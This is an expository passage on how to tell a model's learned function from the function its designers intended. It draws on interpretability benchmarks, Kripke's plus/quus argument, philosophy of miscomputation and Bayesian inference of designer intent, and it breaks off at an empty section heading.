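Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict whether a person would die within five years. The model didn't use body mass index, but the observational method still gave it some credit because body mass index correlates with features the model did use. This can be useful to someone who suspects that a model uses a stand-in for a feature its designer deliberately left out, though the researchers point out that checking correlations directly can also reveal stand-ins.

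*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third method, which uses assumptions about what causes what. If x₂ causes x₁ in the example above, changing x₂ would also change x₁, and the credits are 0.6 and 0.4. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else drives both, the credits are 1 and 0. The data look the same in all three situations, so the assumption has to come from outside the data, and Watson warns that such assumptions can be difficult or impossible to test. The choice of method is still open. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, calculates both interventional and observational values for predictions based on US census data.

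### Reading facts about the world off a model

Many researchers use model-level explanations as if they were system-level ones. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. SHAP is the standard software for Shapley values, and LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for similar inputs. By their count, 42.5% of the papers, and 16.1% of those in leading journals, treated explanations of a model as evidence about the outcome itself. An example is inferring that peer influence makes people download an app because the model's prediction rises with peer influence.

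Wang and colleagues then tested how often this inference works. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, so they knew the rule behind every outcome. For each dataset, they tried several types of model, picked the one with the best predictions, and explained it with both tools. They checked whether each explanation correctly showed if raising a feature raises or lowers the outcome, and whether it had the features in the right order of importance.

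On average, the match was high and SHAP did better than LIME, but the results varied a lot between datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's ranking of the features had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true ranking, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance.

The researchers obtained the "true ranking" in this test by applying SHAP to the rule behind the data. (For LIME, they used a LIME ranking.) A model that had learned the rule perfectly would therefore get a perfect score, even if SHAP were a poor measure of importance. So the ranking test mostly measures how far the learned function is from the labelling function, which somebody needs to know before drawing conclusions about the world from a model.

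More accurate models gave better explanations of the data. An increase of 5 percentage points in accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1. But an accurate model did not always give a good explanation, because equally accurate models can rely on different features, much as D'Amour and colleagues' networks got the same test scores with different rules. In one dataset, Wang and colleagues found a feature that ranked first of 20 for one model and eleventh for another, although the models' accuracies differed by no more than 3 points.

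Correlation between features worsened the match more than any other property of the data. It lets a model use one feature in place of another. In the two-feature example, a model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ would make similar predictions, but their interventional explanations would be opposites. Nonlinear effects and interactions between features also worsened the match.

Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations. Where the models' rankings of the features agreed, they also tended to match the true ranking. The correlation between agreement and match was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. For direction, it was 0.33 and 0.22. Agreement between the models' *predictions* was almost unrelated to whether the rankings were right. The check is worth doing, but it can't catch a badly chosen label, since ten models trained on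 Obermeyer and colleagues' cost labels could agree perfectly while all measuring the wrong thing.

### Marking an explanation against the wrong answer

For a long time, a common way to check an explanation was to ask whether it looked right to people. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, describes the danger of this. People tend to accept an explanation of a cat-and-dog classifier if it highlights the animal in the picture. But if the classifier relied on the sofa behind the cat, a correct explanation would highlight the sofa, and people would mark it wrong.

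Ghidini would replace human judgement with statistics. She proposes defining an explanation as a measurable quantity, such as the average change in the output after scrambling one feature, and testing methods on simulated data with a known answer. This removes personal taste from the evaluation, but it can repeat the same mistake in another form, because she would compare explanations with the truth the researcher built into the data, and a model trained on those data may not have learned that truth.

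Suppose one investigator reports that the prime detector checks for primes, and another reports, correctly, that it checks for oddness. If we mark the reports against the designer's function, the false one gets full marks and the true one fails. If we mark them by how well they predict the model's outputs, "odd" is right for all nineteen numbers and "prime" for only sixteen. Marking against the intention also rewards guessing, because someone who has seen the project's name but never run the model could get full marks.

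The *faithfulness* of an explanation is how closely it matches what the model actually does. To measure it, we need either a model whose workings we know or a way to test claims against the model directly.

### Networks with a known answer

Casper's challenges did not provide such a model, because he trained his networks on the labels alone, so his programs described only what the designer meant the networks to compute. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) instead built networks directly from programs, using *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are x. For the sequence x, a, c, x, it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One layer of the compiled network marks every x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current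 position. An explanation of this network is correct if it identifies those steps.

With Tracr, the known program is the one the model runs, because the compiler wrote it into the weights. That program may still differ from what the designer intended. If the designer wanted the fraction among the *earlier* symbols but included the current one by mistake, the network would include it too. The main drawback is that compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network.

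For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made "semi-synthetic" networks, which are closer to ordinary ones. They assign each step of a known program to a part of a transformer and train the transformer to match the program internally as well as in its outputs. During training, they replace the activations for one step with those from a different input and require the output to change exactly as the program's output would. They also train the network so that parts with no assigned step don't affect the output. The program starts as the designer's intention, and the model gradually learns to compute it. We can't be sure that the model learns it completely, because the swaps cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

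*FIND*, by Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023), tests automated explanation systems by giving them black-box access to a function and asking for a description in words or code. Many of the functions are ordinary code that involves no neural network, so the answer key is the function's own definition. Others are language models instructed to apply a rule, such as responding to words related to some concept. For these, the answer key is the rule the designer intended, so an accurate description of the model's behaviour could lose marks if the model applies the rule oddly. Like any black-box test, *FIND* also can't check whether a system has found the right program.

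In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use language models that nobody built around a known program, except for one network from InterpBench. They know the models' tasks, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but not how the models do them, so they have to test explanations by experimenting on the models.

One part of MIB scores *circuits*, the sets of components and connections that a model uses for a task, in two ways. One score rises as the circuit gets better at the task, so leaving out components that push the model towards wrong answers can raise it. The other measures how close the circuit's performance is to the whole model's, so doing better than the model counts as an error. The second score is the better measure of faithfulness, because a circuit without the model's mistakes describes a more accurate model than the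 one being studied.

The other part of MIB starts from a designer's hypothesis about how a task works, for instance that adding two numbers involves carrying a 1. The goal is to find where the model represents the hypothesized quantity, in this case the carried 1. To test a proposed location, the benchmark changes the activations there and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. This tests the designer's proposed function against the model. Methods guided by the hypothesis did best. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features without that guidance, did no better than individual neurons.

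### Evidence that fits more than one explanation

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In one, researchers gave a BERT model random parameters, so it had learned nothing. A simple probe could still use its activations to predict, with better than chance accuracy, whether a film review was positive. Even a random network's activations contain some information about the words it receives, so the probe's accuracy came from the data and not from anything the model had learned.

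To avoid false discoveries of this kind, the paper proposes running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. This can take little compute, because with 20 randomised versions the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A harder problem is *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper scores an explanation e by its average error over a range of questions about the network:

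L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))]

Here q is a question, q(C) is the network's answer, Sₑ(q) is the answer the explanation implies, and D measures the difference between the two answers. The task is *identifiable* if only one explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

On the prime detector's six training numbers, "prime" and "odd" both have zero error, so testing the detector on those numbers doesn't identify the function it computes. Testing it on 9 as well rules out "prime", and testing it on all nineteen numbers leaves a single function. But no number of these tests would narrow down what the designer intended, because the detector would give the same answers whatever the designer had wanted.

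Experiments on a network's internals can also leave more than one explanation possible. If two components can each produce the right answer alone, switching off just one changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Only switching off both would reveal that they do. The paper therefore recommends more targeted interventions. When too many kinds of explanation are allowed, it recommends restricting them, for instance to simple ones. This doesn't always leave a single explanation, because in one of the paper's examples the two simplest are mirror images of each other.

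### Asking authors to state their target

The *Dead Salmons* paper asks researchers to say what their explanation is about and which alternatives remain. Two position papers from 2026 make similar demands. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to name their *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to measure, and the *equivalence class*, the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart.

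In a language model that refuses harmful requests, a probe can show that a layer contains information about refusal, and changing the activations there can show that they affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes that the researcher has found the model's only refusal mechanism. A researcher's name for a feature can also go beyond the evidence. If the honest texts in a dataset are also more formal than the dishonest ones, a feature that separates them could represent either honesty or formality.

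To find out how common such overstatements are, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers, comparing the strength of each claim's wording with what its method could establish. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports. Typically, researchers can decode some information from a layer and write that the model "encodes" it.

This figure depends heavily on the dictionary. Joshi and colleagues classed "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as the strongest type of claim, even when an author hedged with "may". When they stopped counting claims that looked too strong only because of conventional phrases like these, the share fell to 47.0%. Language models also did most of the rating. Seven rated every claim, and they agreed moderately on the size of the gap (0.56, where 1 is perfect). Joshi and colleagues say the result concerns how readers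 could interpret the wording and should not be used as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that published papers making a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy behind the claim, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if they failed. One of their examples is a 2023 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues, which describes a circuit in GPT-2 for identifying who receives something in a sentence. The evidence came from swapping activations, which can show that a component affects the output. According to Lin and Liu, the paper didn't state the further assumption that the circuit includes every pathway that matters.

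Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else the claim needed, and another three used a score this way but included some caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person rated them, so we can't tell from these numbers how common the problem is.

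They then did a larger audit of 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. But the two raters saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, so they couldn't tell what sections a paper had. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence on this point.

Some researchers would reject the demand altogether. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose test tasks that stand in for a real goal and judge a method by how well it does on them. If a method reliably catches a dangerous model, it may not matter whether anyone has identified the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to the real goal only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail at that goal. This seems right if people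 will use the method in new conditions, but the pragmatists have a good case if people will use it only where they have tested it. Lin and Liu's rules wouldn't apply to the pragmatists then anyway, as long as they made no causal claims.

Other researchers think that each network carries out one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. *Dead Salmons* answers that these researchers need identifiability more than anyone, because they have to show that their evidence singles out that algorithm. Lin and Liu also consider the worry that authors will fill the required sections with stock phrases. They want reviewers to tell real assumptions from routine ones. That may be hard for reviewers who, by Lin and Liu's own account, have rarely seen such assumptions written down.

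An author can meet this demand briefly. For the prime detector, someone who had seen only the inputs and outputs could write that the claim concerns the model's answers for the numbers from 2 to 20, that those answers match whether each number is odd, and that the evidence doesn't show which program the network uses.

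## What makes one function the intended one?

Anyone who tries all nineteen numbers on the prime detector will learn that it detects odd numbers. Its "yes" for 9 counts as a mistake only because its designer wanted primes, which the example stipulated. With a real model, something has to make it true that people intended one function and not another. Philosophers disagree about what that could be, and some doubt that anything does.

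### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because the function you have always meant by "plus" is *quaddition*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

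All your past answers fit both functions. If you have added numbers above the limit where the functions start to differ, the sceptic can pick a higher limit. He wants to know what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. He isn't accusing you of bad arithmetic or a bad memory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains.

Saying that you learned to add by counting doesn't settle which function you meant. To find 68 + 57, you count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, and count the whole heap. But by "count" you might have meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting for small heaps and a different result for larger ones. Any rule you use to explain another is open to the same doubt.

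Appealing instead to your disposition to say 125 to anyone who asks raises two problems. Nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and dispositions include mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6. We would like to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but her answers couldn't be wrong if she meant whatever function they follow.

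The same objection applies to models. The learned function is whatever the model computes, so the model can't depart from it. If we treated the learned function as the intended one, the prime detector would be a perfect odd-number detector, and no model would ever make an error.

### Broken adders and working quadders

Kripke extended the argument to machines in a long footnote and in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs from a transcript. Kripke was attacking the idea that the mind is like a program running on the brain, but his argument about machines doesn't depend on any view of the mind.

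Suppose we say that a machine multiplies. It can't give the product of every pair of numbers, because its memory is limited. Even with unlimited memory, a physical machine would eventually break down. Its lifetime outputs will therefore fit both multiplication and "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero for the rest.

Kripke argues that we can't identify the intended function by asking what the machine would output if it didn't malfunction. Malfunctioning isn't a physical property of the machine. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, so we have to know which program it should be running before we can identify a malfunction. A calculator that gives 5 for 68 + 57 could be a broken adder or a working quadder, and even an answer of 125 could come from a broken quadder. Normally the manufacturer can tell us which program was intended,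 but Kripke asks about a machine that has fallen from the sky.

When Feser (2012) set out the argument on his blog in *Kripke contra computationalism*, several readers objected that one could open the machine and look. One of them, a former programmer, thought that even the logic gates of a calculator from an alien planet would reveal whether it added or quadded. He has a good point, because a quadder needs some part that checks whether a number has reached 57, and an engineer could find it. But that part wouldn't show whether somebody wanted the limit or put it there by mistake.

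Burgess notes that we can match physical states to a program in different ways, so even a single gate needs some interpretation. Take a gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the gate computes AND. If high stands for 0, it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that Kripke's charge of circularity doesn't defeat the usual account of how physical systems compute functions. If he is right, we can say which function a machine computes, but we still need a standard for calling that function the wrong one.

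A neural network's parameters are stored in a file, and together with the code that runs them they determine what the chip should output. If a fault in the chip changes an answer, engineers blame the chip. This gives them a practical way to define hardware errors, but deciding what the file should contain is harder.

Some people answer Kripke by saying that the machine's function is the simplest one that fits its behaviour. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis instead appeal to how "natural" a function is, independently of human concerns. Burgess can respond to that only with disbelief. Simplicity is also an unreliable guide to what designers want. Oddness is simpler than primality and fits the prime detector's six training labels, so this standard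 would wrongly pick oddness as the function its designer intended.

### Can a machine compute wrongly?

Engineers say that a machine has gone wrong even though philosophers haven't settled this question. Philosophers of computing call such failures *miscomputation*. One of these philosophers, Gualtiero Piccinini, distinguishes five cases by what we compare the machine with. The examples here are for a device that is meant to detect primes.

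| What the machine fails to match | Example |
|---|---|
| The designer's intentions | The designer thinks all odd numbers are prime and plans a circuit that checks for oddness |
| The blueprint | The blueprint includes a division by 3, but the factory leaves it out |
| The machine as built | A sound part burns out |
| Correct programming | A programmer types 5 instead of 3 |
| Correct use | A user enters 21 in a device that only takes numbers up to 20 |

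Our trained detector has no broken parts and no mistyped code, so it fails only in the first way, unless we count the choice of six examples as a kind of programming.

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that none of the five is a computational error. Four are mistakes by people, and he calls the burnt-out part a hardware problem. Suppose a gate adds two input voltages, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5. It computes AND. If wear lowers the threshold to 0.5, it computes OR. In Dewhurst's view, the worn gate has malfunctioned, but it computes OR correctly. Its present structure determines the rule it follows, whatever its designer wanted.

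Tucker, whose work Dewhurst discusses, separates a machine's *actual function*, which depends on its physical structure, from its *proper function*, which depends on what people designed it to do or on the history that selected it. He says a machine miscomputes when these functions don't match. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, so the two philosophers mostly disagree about the word. Baker, in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, would object to leaving purpose out. She argues that an artefact's intended function is part of what it is, so a dead telephone really is malfunctioning, whatever concepts we apply to it.

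For a trained model, the actual function is the learned function and the proper function is the intended one. Dewhurst's view suits researchers who only want to know what a model does. Anyone who claims that a model does the wrong thing needs a proper function and has to explain where that function comes from.

### The designer's specification

The most obvious source of the intended function is the designer. In *Computational Intention*, Turner (2020) explains that a statement becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority over a program. His first example is the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers as the largest number that divides both, which for 12 and 18 is 6. By itself, this definition is a piece of mathematics and doesn't mention any program.

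The same definition can also be a theory. Suppose you find a program on a scrap of paper, run it on a few pairs of numbers, and guess that it computes the greatest common divisor. If it then gives a different result for some pair, you will drop the guess. If the definition were your specification, you would change the program instead. We can therefore tell which role a statement has by asking whether people would revise it or the program if the two disagreed.

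This explains much of the confusion about what an interpretation of a model should provide. "It answers yes to primes and no to everything else" could be a theory of our detector or a specification for it. The detector answers yes to 9, so the statement is false if it is a theory, but the detector is at fault if it is a specification. The words and the outputs are the same in both cases, so which one it is depends on how people use the statement.

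But a specification can be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of an app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. The specification might require it to block every number on a list and to update the list every few days. If a call centre rings from a new number, the app will meet its specification but let through a call the user wanted blocked. Turner describes finding out what clients want as building a theory, which designers test and revise until it is stable. It is then "hardened into a rule", a phrase he takes from Wittgenstein.

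There is an intention behind the specification, and Kripke's sceptic can ask what determines that intention. The answer Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is that we may say a person means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours in enough cases. Designers and clients do much the same when they compare examples. This won't satisfy someone who wants a deeper fact about meaning, but it is usually enough to get software built.

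### What training selected

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and other philosophers hold that its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective. On this account, things can have functions without a designer.

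A trained network has a similar history. Its parameters have their present values largely because earlier changes to them reduced its error on the training data. One could say that a component's function is whatever it did to reduce that error. An investigator could then look for the function in the training record, without asking what anyone intended.

Burgess doubts that natural selection produces purposes. He thinks a Darwinian can say that the heart moves blood around the body, but not that this is its purpose. Jeff Buechner, whose account of Kripke is the one Feser follows, objects that for any program selection might have given us, some other program would have had the same survival value. Our detector illustrates this, since "prime" and "odd" have the same error on the six training numbers.

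A defender could reply that the component that reduced the error responded to oddness, so detecting oddness is its function. Philosophers have had a similar argument about frogs, which snap at any small, dark, moving thing. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake if its visual system has the function of detecting flies, but not if the function is to detect small, dark, moving things. Likewise, if the detector's function is to detect oddness, it makes no mistake about 9.

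A worse problem with inferring a designer's aim from the history of training is that training rewards agreement with the labels. If the designer mislabels 9 as prime, training favours a "yes" for 9, even though the designer wanted the model to answer "no". At best, the history of training identifies the labelling function. We could widen the history to include the reasons why a company chose this model and its customers kept using it, but then we would again be relying on people's aims to determine which function is intended.

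### What makes the best sense of the system

Daniel Dennett holds that a thing's function is the one that the best overall interpretation gives it, even if its inventor disagrees. He starts from how we predict things. You can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing how it works, by assuming that it will do what a clock of that design should do. Dennett calls this the *design stance*.

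One of his examples is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Somebody moves it to Panama, where it also accepts a local coin, the quarter-balboa. In the United States, accepting that coin would be an error. But if the machine's new owner chose it because it takes quarter-balboas, accepting them is now correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Trained models also move between jobs, so an account that lets the intended function change with use has an advantage over one that relies on the original specification.

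Schweizer argues in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* that which computation a device performs always depends on what an observer ascribes to it and is never intrinsic to the device. Dennett doesn't treat all interpretations as equally good, because some predict much better than others.

Prediction alone, however, supports the learned function, since "it detects odd numbers" predicts the detector's answers better than "it detects primes" does. To conclude that the device is a poor prime detector, an interpreter has to consider other evidence, such as the label on the box and users' complaints. That is sensible, but it means that most of the evidence for the intended function is about people. Two interpreters who weigh that evidence differently could reach different answers, and Dennett accepts that sometimes no further fact would make one of them right.

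### What the task requires

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying information-processing systems at three levels. The *computational level* covers what the system computes and why that suits its task. Below it are the algorithm and the hardware. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that researchers who studied language models before "mechanistic interpretability" became popular sometimes used "mechanisms" to mean the internal implementation of an algorithm, following Marr. A mechanistic explanation in this sense could be complete without covering why the function suits the task.

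Marr uses the example of a cash register. He explains why it should add prices rather than multiply them by appealing to what we expect of shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods shouldn't affect the total, and neither should sorting them into piles and paying for each pile separately. If you buy something and return it, you should end up having spent nothing.

Marr claimed that these rules define addition. They certainly exclude quaddition, because it makes the total depend on how the items are grouped. Suppose you buy three items priced at 30, 30 and 5. If the register combines the first two first, it gets 60, and 60 quus 5 is 5. If it combines the last two first, it gets 35, and 30 quus 35 is 65.

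But the rules also allow a register that starts again from 0 after 999, like an old car's mileage counter. It would charge 100 for two items priced at 600 and 500, yet satisfy all of Marr's rules. We can exclude it by adding a rule that replacing an item with a more expensive one always raises the total. If prices are whole numbers of cents and refunds count as negative amounts, only addition satisfies all the rules.

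This is the only one of the four answers that gives reasons for preferring a function. Someone who knows those reasons can use them to test any candidate, including one the designer proposed. Its weakness is that somebody has to describe the task. The rules for the cash register come from what shoppers and shopkeepers expect, and not every task has such precise expectations.

### Two patients and four answers

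The answers can differ widely for the hospital algorithm, which predicted patients' costs when the hospital wanted to find those in need. Suppose Anna has five chronic conditions but will cost only $6,000 next year because she struggles to get to appointments, while Ben has three and will cost $9,000. The algorithm forecasts both costs correctly and ranks Ben first for extra help. Whether that ranking is an error depends on which function counts as the intended one.

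| Source of the intended function | What the algorithm should compute | Is it an error to rank Ben first? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's specification | Next year's spending | No |
| Selection by training | Next year's spending | No |
| The best interpretation of its use | Probably medical need | Probably |
| The task | Who would benefit most from the help | It depends on the help |

All the answers in these rows are a little less certain than they look. The first would be yes if the hospital had written its own specification asking for the sickest patients. The second could change if we included the hospital's reasons for buying the algorithm. An interpreter would notice that the hospital gives high scorers dedicated nurses, which suggests the score is meant to measure need, but also that the programme exists partly to save money.

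The last row is the hardest to satisfy. An algorithm that counted chronic conditions would rank Anna first and satisfy most interpreters, but it would send the nurse to the wrong patient if a nurse could do a lot for Ben's conditions and very little for Anna's. If the nurse's main job were to get people to their appointments, however, Anna should come first.

The developer's specification matters for deciding who should fix what, and perhaps who should pay. A hospital deciding whether to keep the algorithm should care much more about the task. Selection by training seems the least helpful answer here, because it depends only on the cost labels, which were the problem.

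### Where intentions run out

So far we have assumed that there is an intention to find. A team of designers may not share a single intention, even if each member has a clear one. Suppose three designers agree that a patient should join the programme if she is severely ill *and* the programme would help her, and they are considering one patient.

| | Is she severely ill? | Would it help her? | Should she join? |
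|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| Finance officer | yes | no | no |
| Engineer | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The majority answers to the first two questions, together with the rule that everyone accepts, imply that she should join, but most of the team votes against it. A model that followed the team's votes on joining would reject her, while one that applied the rule to the team's votes on the first two questions would accept her. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining opinions can always avoid such conflicts while meeting a few modest conditions. Until the team chooses a procedure, there may be no fact about which of the two models it intended.

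Software teams use surveys, prototypes and focus groups to bring people's intentions together. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) argues that machine learning developers still need a systematic process for handling requirements, starting from the needs of the people affected. A good process might produce an agreement that didn't exist before, so the result wouldn't necessarily be what the team had wanted all along.

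A designer's intentions can also leave the right output undetermined for inputs that nobody foresaw. The designer of our detector never thought about 23, but the meaning of "prime" already settles that case, at least for anyone not persuaded by Kripke's sceptic. The case of −7 is less clear, because only positive whole numbers can be prime in school mathematics, while −7 also counts as prime in some parts of algebra. If the designer had no view about −7, there is no right answer, so the detector's output shouldn't count as an error.

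In other cases, people build a model from data because nobody can write the function down. For example, no one has a definition that picks out all and only the photographs that contain a stop sign. The designers can still intend a definite function if they defer to some other standard. For stop signs, that might be what careful drivers would agree on. For pneumonia, it would be whether the patient has the disease, whatever the doctors wrote in the records. The difference matters when the labels are in doubt. If every careful driver agreed that a picture showed a stop sign, it would be hard to say they were all mistaken, but every doctor could be wrong about whether a patient has pneumonia.

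### Is a trained model a specification?

Christian Kästner, who studies software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that a trained model is more like a specification than an implementation. He relies on engineers' distinction between *verification*, which checks whether a program meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. A classifier that misses a stop sign hasn't violated a written definition of stop signs, because there isn't one. The model is the most exact statement of the rule anyone has, so we should ask whether it is the right rule, which is a question of validation. In their seminar slides *Requirements and Risks*, El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020) draw the practical conclusion that if the implementation is correct but the result is wrong, the model could be the wrong one.

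Turner's question about what people revise is a good test of this. If engineers compress the classifier to run on a phone and the phone version gives a different answer from the original, they will normally fix the phone version, so the original is acting as its specification. If the original misses a stop sign, they will retrain it. Retraining it doesn't refute Kästner, because people also revise bad specifications. A trained model fits quite well into the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of software as a series of layers, in which each layer sets the standard for the one below and has to meet the standard set by the one above.

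The comparison is also weaker because people give a specification its authority, usually after reading it. Nobody has read the classifier's rule or agreed to what it does with untried photographs. When it misses a sign half covered in snow, people treat the miss as an error rather than concluding that snowy signs don't count. In Turner's terms, the model is closer to an early theory of what the client wants, which somebody has drawn from examples and still has to test.

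Kästner's argument also applies less well where people can say what they want. An engineer can verify the prime detector against the definition of a prime, as with any other program, even though nothing went wrong in its training. Many tasks can be only partly specified. A hospital may be unable to define medical need but still insist that a patient's score shouldn't fall if she gets sicker and nothing else changes, and an engineer can check a model against that requirement. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner and colleagues (2021) call the lack of specifications a key difference between machine learning and traditional software engineering, but add that software engineers routinely cope with "iffy specifications" too.

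## What would it take to infer the intention from training data?

The prime detector's training labels don't prove that anyone wanted to detect primes, but they are evidence. The designer picked some numbers and presumably tried to label them correctly, so an investigator who knows how people do such things can reason back to what the designer probably wanted. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule. For a candidate intention h and a training set with inputs x and labels y,

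P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(x | h) × P(y | x, h).

The left-hand side is the probability that the designer intended h, given the data. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the right-hand side has to be rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1. The investigator has to supply every term on the right. P(h), the *prior*, is how probable h was before anyone looked at the data. P(x | h) describes how a designer who wanted h would have chosen the examples, and P(y | x, h) how that designer would have labelled them, mistakes included. The investigator also needs a list of candidates, because the calculation can't identify an intention that nobody has thought of.

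Suppose that, in the training set of seven numbers where the designer mislabelled 9 as prime, the only candidate rules are "prime" and "odd", the designer chose the numbers without regard to the rule, and each label has a 5% chance of being a slip. All seven labels are correct if the designer meant "odd", and one is a slip if the designer meant "prime", so the labels favour "odd" by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. If the project's name had led the investigator to consider "prime" 100 times as likely beforehand, "prime" would still lead by about 5 to 1. The investigator would then correctly treat the 9 as a mistake, but only because of the name.

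### How the examples were chosen

How a designer picks examples can matter as much as the labels. Tenenbaum studied this with a number game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A simple hidden program accepts some of the numbers up to 100. The player sees a few of the accepted numbers and guesses which others the program would accept.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people think of powers of two, although all four numbers are also even. From 2 to 100, there are six powers of two and 50 even numbers. If somebody drew each example at random from the intended set, the probability of these four would be (1/6)⁴ for powers of two and (1/50)⁴ for even numbers. The examples are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable if the intended set is powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this preference for the smaller set the *size principle*.

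Now suppose that somebody drew four numbers at random from 1 to 100 and then checked whether the program accepted them. The probability of drawing these four is (1/100)⁴ whatever the program does, and both rules accept all of them. The ratio is 1, so the examples don't favour either rule. If the two rules were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the program also accepts 10 is 50%, compared with 0.02% when the examples came from the intended set. (These figures, like the others worked out here for number rules, are illustrative calculations.)

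Psychologists call drawing examples from the intended set *strong sampling* and drawing them regardless of that set *weak sampling*. An investigator who doesn't know which process took place can include both in the calculation. If each has the same prior probability, the odds still favor powers of two by about 4,500 to 1, because four numbers like these would be very unlikely under weak sampling. This assumes there is no third process, but a designer who wanted even numbers might have typed the first ones that came to mind, and a programmer could easily think of 16, 8, 2 and 64.

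Tenenbaum told his eight participants that the examples were random members of the set, and asked them how likely each of 30 other numbers was to belong. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. A Bayesian model with the size principle fit their ratings well (R² = 0.91, where 1 is perfect), and a version without it did worse (0.74). However, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but still not consistently.

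The size principle also needs a sensible prior. Tenenbaum mentions a rival rule, "all powers of two, except 32 or 4". It accepts only four numbers, so the examples favour it over the ordinary rule by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People reject it because they think hardly anyone would want such a rule. His model leaves it out of the 5,083 candidates, which are familiar mathematical properties and ranges of consecutive numbers. He chose these partly because people's judgements of which numbers are similar suggest that they think in those terms. The inference works because the person guessing and the person setting the puzzle find the same rules natural.

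Designers often collect training inputs from some source and then label them, which is closer to weak sampling. Bayes' rule then only removes the candidates that don't fit the labels, and the relative probabilities of the rest depend on the prior alone. Strong sampling wouldn't have helped much with the prime detector either, because the sets of primes and odd numbers are almost the same size. From 2 to 20 there are eight primes and eleven other numbers, or nine odd numbers and ten even ones. If the designer drew three examples of "yes" from the intended set and three of "no" from outside it, and all six labels fit both candidates, the likelihood ratio for "prime" over "odd" would be (90/88)³, or only about 1.07 to 1.

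### One example that doesn't fit

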